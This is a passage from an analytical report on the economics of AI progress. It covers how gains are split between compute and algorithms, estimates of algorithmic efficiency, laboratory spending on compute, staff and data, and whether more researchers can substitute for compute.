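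If new algorithms improve performance more at large scale, there is no single correct way to divide the gains between compute and algorithms. Suppose that with C units of compute, an old method performs at level C and a new one at level C^1.25. A laboratory that moves from the old method with 10^4 units to the new method with 10^8 units raises its performance from 10^4 to 10^10, or six powers of ten.

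If the laboratory changes its method first, performance rises from 10^4 to 10^5, and the extra compute then adds the other five powers of ten, so algorithms get 17% of the credit. If it adds the compute first, performance rises to 10^8, and the new method then adds the other two powers of ten, so algorithms get 33%. The share credited to algorithms doubles even though the starting and final performance are the same in both cases.

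The choice of baseline has an even larger effect. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use mixture of experts, a technique in which only part of the model works on each token. Algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% a year when these models are compared with LSTMs. It doesn't grow at all when they are compared with ordinary Transformers, because the technique gives the same twofold saving at every size. Since nothing new is invented after the first model, the measured progress comes entirely from using more compute with a design that makes better use of it.

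Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past algorithmic advances worked best at large scale, but suggest that the growth of compute may have caused this. Developers who expect bigger budgets every year have little reason to look for methods that work best on small ones. If compute stopped growing, they might find different algorithms. The experiments therefore show how much compute past algorithms needed, and future ones may need a different amount.

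### Later estimates of algorithmic progress

Newer estimates cover more recent models but don't agree any better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many tests into one scale, has a main estimate of sixfold a year. It assumes that gains do not depend on scale, but an appendix explains that without this assumption they could be larger at some levels of compute than at others. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a range of 16-fold to 60-fold for how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match a level of performance already reached. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest of these estimates, 1.6-fold, for models with the same data and number of parameters.

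The next table turns these rates into shares of progress. It assumes that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, the rate *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives for the past decade.

| Estimate | Yearly gain from algorithms | Algorithms' share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | 25% |
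| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 44% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 56% |
| Epoch AI, best guess in February 2026 | 10-fold | 62% |
| MIRI, top of its range | 60-fold | 75% |

Compute is the larger source of growth in the first two rows and the smaller one in the rest. Epoch AI's best guess has an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold, which alone would put algorithms' share anywhere from 33% to 74%. The rows also measure different things, so not all of the spread between them is error.

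The estimates vary partly because a trend may rest on very few models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to an implausible 244 million-fold in a year. Less obvious accidents of timing can distort the other estimates too.

Keeping the target fixed reduces some of these problems. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on one measure of performance fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The improvement is real and large, but it is in matching a model that is now very weak.

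### What laboratories spend on compute, staff and data

AI laboratories spend more on compute than on anything else, as far as outsiders can tell. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in AI computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade.

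Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. Roughly $4.1 billion (42%) went to compute for research and development, $2.7 billion (28%) to compute for serving customers, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. The total is based on the company's own "optimistic" projections from December 2025, so the final accounts may differ.

The training runs that produce released models use less than half of research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments and other preparatory training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found further evidence in the financial documents the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published when they went public.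 The rest of the compute went to trying out ideas at different scales, generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released.

This makes "compute" and "algorithms" hard to separate as survey answers. When researchers use thousands of GPUs to find a method that halves the cost of training, growth accounting credits the saving to algorithms and leaves out the GPUs used in the search, because it counts only the compute that trained the final model. So a respondent who says that progress depends on better algorithms may be describing work that needs most of a laboratory's research chips.

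Figures for staff and data are much poorer. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models, and others that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. They found few estimates of what laboratories spend on data. The best clues are in Epoch AI's review, which reports that Surge AI, a supplier of human-made training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. That spending includes training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise during reinforcement learning. Nobody has published a separate figure for human feedback.

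High spending on an input shows that the input is important, but not that it is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues derive this for a firm that minimizes the cost of its research. For that firm, a 1% increase in an input raises output most for the input it spends most on, but an extra dollar raises output by the same amount whichever input it buys. If a dollar spent on staff raised output more than a dollar spent on compute, the firm could save money by moving spending from compute to staff, and it would do so until the two returns were equal.

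Real laboratories may be far from this balance, because they cannot always buy chips when they want them and hiring takes months. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has moved to secure more compute as demand for its models has grown, and that SpaceX now rents some data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. These rentals are better evidence of a shortage than the amount spent on compute, though they partly reflect the need to serve customers rather than do research.

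The way laboratories use compute is also changing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. In effect, the company was using compute to add something like extra engineers. How far this can go depends on whether labour and compute can replace each other.

### Whether more researchers can make up for less compute

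Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with this formula:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, K is compute and L is labour, which could come from people or AI systems. The weight of compute is a, a number between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), measures how easily one input replaces the other. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one eventually limits output no matter how much there is of the other. When it is above 1, they are substitutes. When it is exactly 1, the formula becomes the simpler one for compute and researchers at the start of this report, C^0.6 × L^0.4, with a as the exponent on compute.

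In this example, a = 0.5 and compute is fixed at 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, then r is −1, and ten times the labour gives an output of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. If the elasticity is 2, then r is 0.5, and the same increase gives (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3. The table shows the output for other amounts of labour.

| Labour, with compute fixed | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
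|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output never goes above 2, even with unlimited labour. But when labour only doubles, output is nearly the same in all three columns. Hiring decisions of the usual size are therefore weak evidence about whether compute would limit a laboratory that suddenly had the equivalent of 100 times as many researchers. The same applies to CSET's respondents, who imagined having twice their project's budget, because the elasticity hardly matters in that range.

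Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. The two inputs are probably good substitutes if the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, and complements if the ratio hardly moved.

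In the first version of the analysis, the elasticity is 2.58. If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a company would use about six times as much compute for each employee. But to learn whether an idea works in the best AI models, a researcher has to test it at close to their size, and those models keep growing. The second version therefore counts how many experiments near that size a company can afford. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, although the price of each operation fell. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10, which is impossible in the economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

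One practical reason to take the second version seriously is that small experiments can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Researchers can find such failures only by running tests that use a lot of compute. But if they could learn to predict large-scale results from small experiments, more skilled labour would reduce the need for compute.

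The data are too weak to settle which version is right, with only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. But at OpenAI in 2024, experiments used an estimated nine times as much compute as final training runs. A ratio that is wrong by the same factor in every year would not affect the elasticity, because the analysis uses only changes. However, fixing the ratio also meant assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

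The first estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated that price differently, the estimate fell to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but this one changes the conclusion from substitutes to complements.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They list several possible bottlenecks in AI research, including skilled people, compute for experiments, compute for training and high-quality data, but don't claim to know which is the tightest. They think the best test would be for laboratories to give teams random amounts of labour and compute. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest surveying managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute,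 and with twice both.

That survey would improve on the existing ones, but doubling may be too small a change. In the example above, a manager would have to distinguish a 33% gain from a 46% gain to tell an elasticity of 0.5 from one of 2. METR's developers misjudged their own speed by 39 percentage points. Asking about ten times as many researchers would separate the two cases much more clearly, though few managers have seen an increase anywhere near that large.

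There is some experimental evidence on whether compute can replace skilled labour. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The result comes from a single task and a single agent run, so it is only an early sign that buying more AI labour does not yet relieve a shortage of good researchers.

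### Text, synthetic data and training environments

Better data may explain much of the progress that is attributed to algorithms in growth accounting. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't differ enough to make that plausible. Ho thinks most of the improvement came from filtering web text, mixing sources more carefully and adding synthetic data generated by other models. He also notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms that need ever larger scale.

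Direct comparisons of datasets suggest smaller gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which most older web datasets differed by no more than a factor of three in how efficiently models learned from them, although the researchers claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. Gains of this size matter, but they explain only a small part of a million-fold improvement.

Synthetic data can save a lot of compute when a small model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. But somebody has to train the larger model first, and analysts usually leave that compute out of the total. Learning from a stronger model helps companies that are catching up far more than the company in front, which has no stronger model to learn from.

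A shortage of human-written text seemed likely after Hoffmann and colleagues showed that larger models need proportionally more of it. Genewein and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think developers may overcome this shortage "relatively smoothly" by training models on the models' own interactions with simulations and the real world. They present this as a possibility rather than a measured result.

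Training environments are one way to do this. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering text to be a one-time gain, while developers could keep producing environments and other data for the later stages of training, perhaps with help from AI systems. If so, the supply of data would depend less on how much text exists than on how fast people can design good tasks and reliable ways to mark the answers. An environment for medical diagnosis, for example, needs a doctor to decide what counts as a correct diagnosis. The shortage of experts that Prolific's respondents described could then slow progress at the frontier, even in a laboratory with plenty of text.

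Environments also need chips, because a model learns by attempting each task many times. It is not known how much an extra billion dollars spent on environments would add compared with the same amount spent on compute.

### Survey answers that this evidence can check

CSET's respondents and AI Impacts' participants both ranked compute first when they looked back over a decade. Growth accounting for 2012 to 2023 supports that ranking, since compute contributed more than algorithms in the central estimate. If the benefits of algorithms depend on scale, compute's share of the progress is even larger.

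AI Impacts asked about the price of computing, not the amount. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar improved about 1.5-fold a year, while investment grew 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, investment contributed more than twice as much to the growth in compute. The participants' ranking could still be right, because the survey described a larger change in price than in funding. But these estimates are evidence against interpreting the ranking to mean that cheaper hardware was the main reason compute grew.

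CSET's survey respondents put better algorithms first when asked what would drive AI progress over the following decade. Epoch AI's best guess for recent years, a tenfold annual gain from algorithms and data, fits that forecast because it exceeds the growth in training compute. But the estimate's range starts at twofold, so it cannot confirm the forecast. The forecast would also be weaker evidence against the importance of compute if most of the new algorithms turned out to need large experiments or large models.

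The evidence fits less well with Bhatia's view that a lack of GPUs no longer holds developers back. Companies that are tripling their compute budgets and renting chips from a rival do not appear to have enough compute. She may well be right that spending on human expertise has lagged behind, but nobody outside the laboratories can test this without public figures for spending on human feedback.

None of this evidence bears on the finding that about half of CSET's respondents would hire first. Growth accounting covers published models, and the spending figures come from a handful of companies whose influence on the best systems far exceeds their share of the field's researchers. Neither source captures a university team that lacks a programmer or a project that fails because nobody agreed on its goal. If a laboratory pays for a set of labels, finds that its instructions were unclear and pays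 for them again, its accounts show the higher spending on data but not the communication problem behind it.
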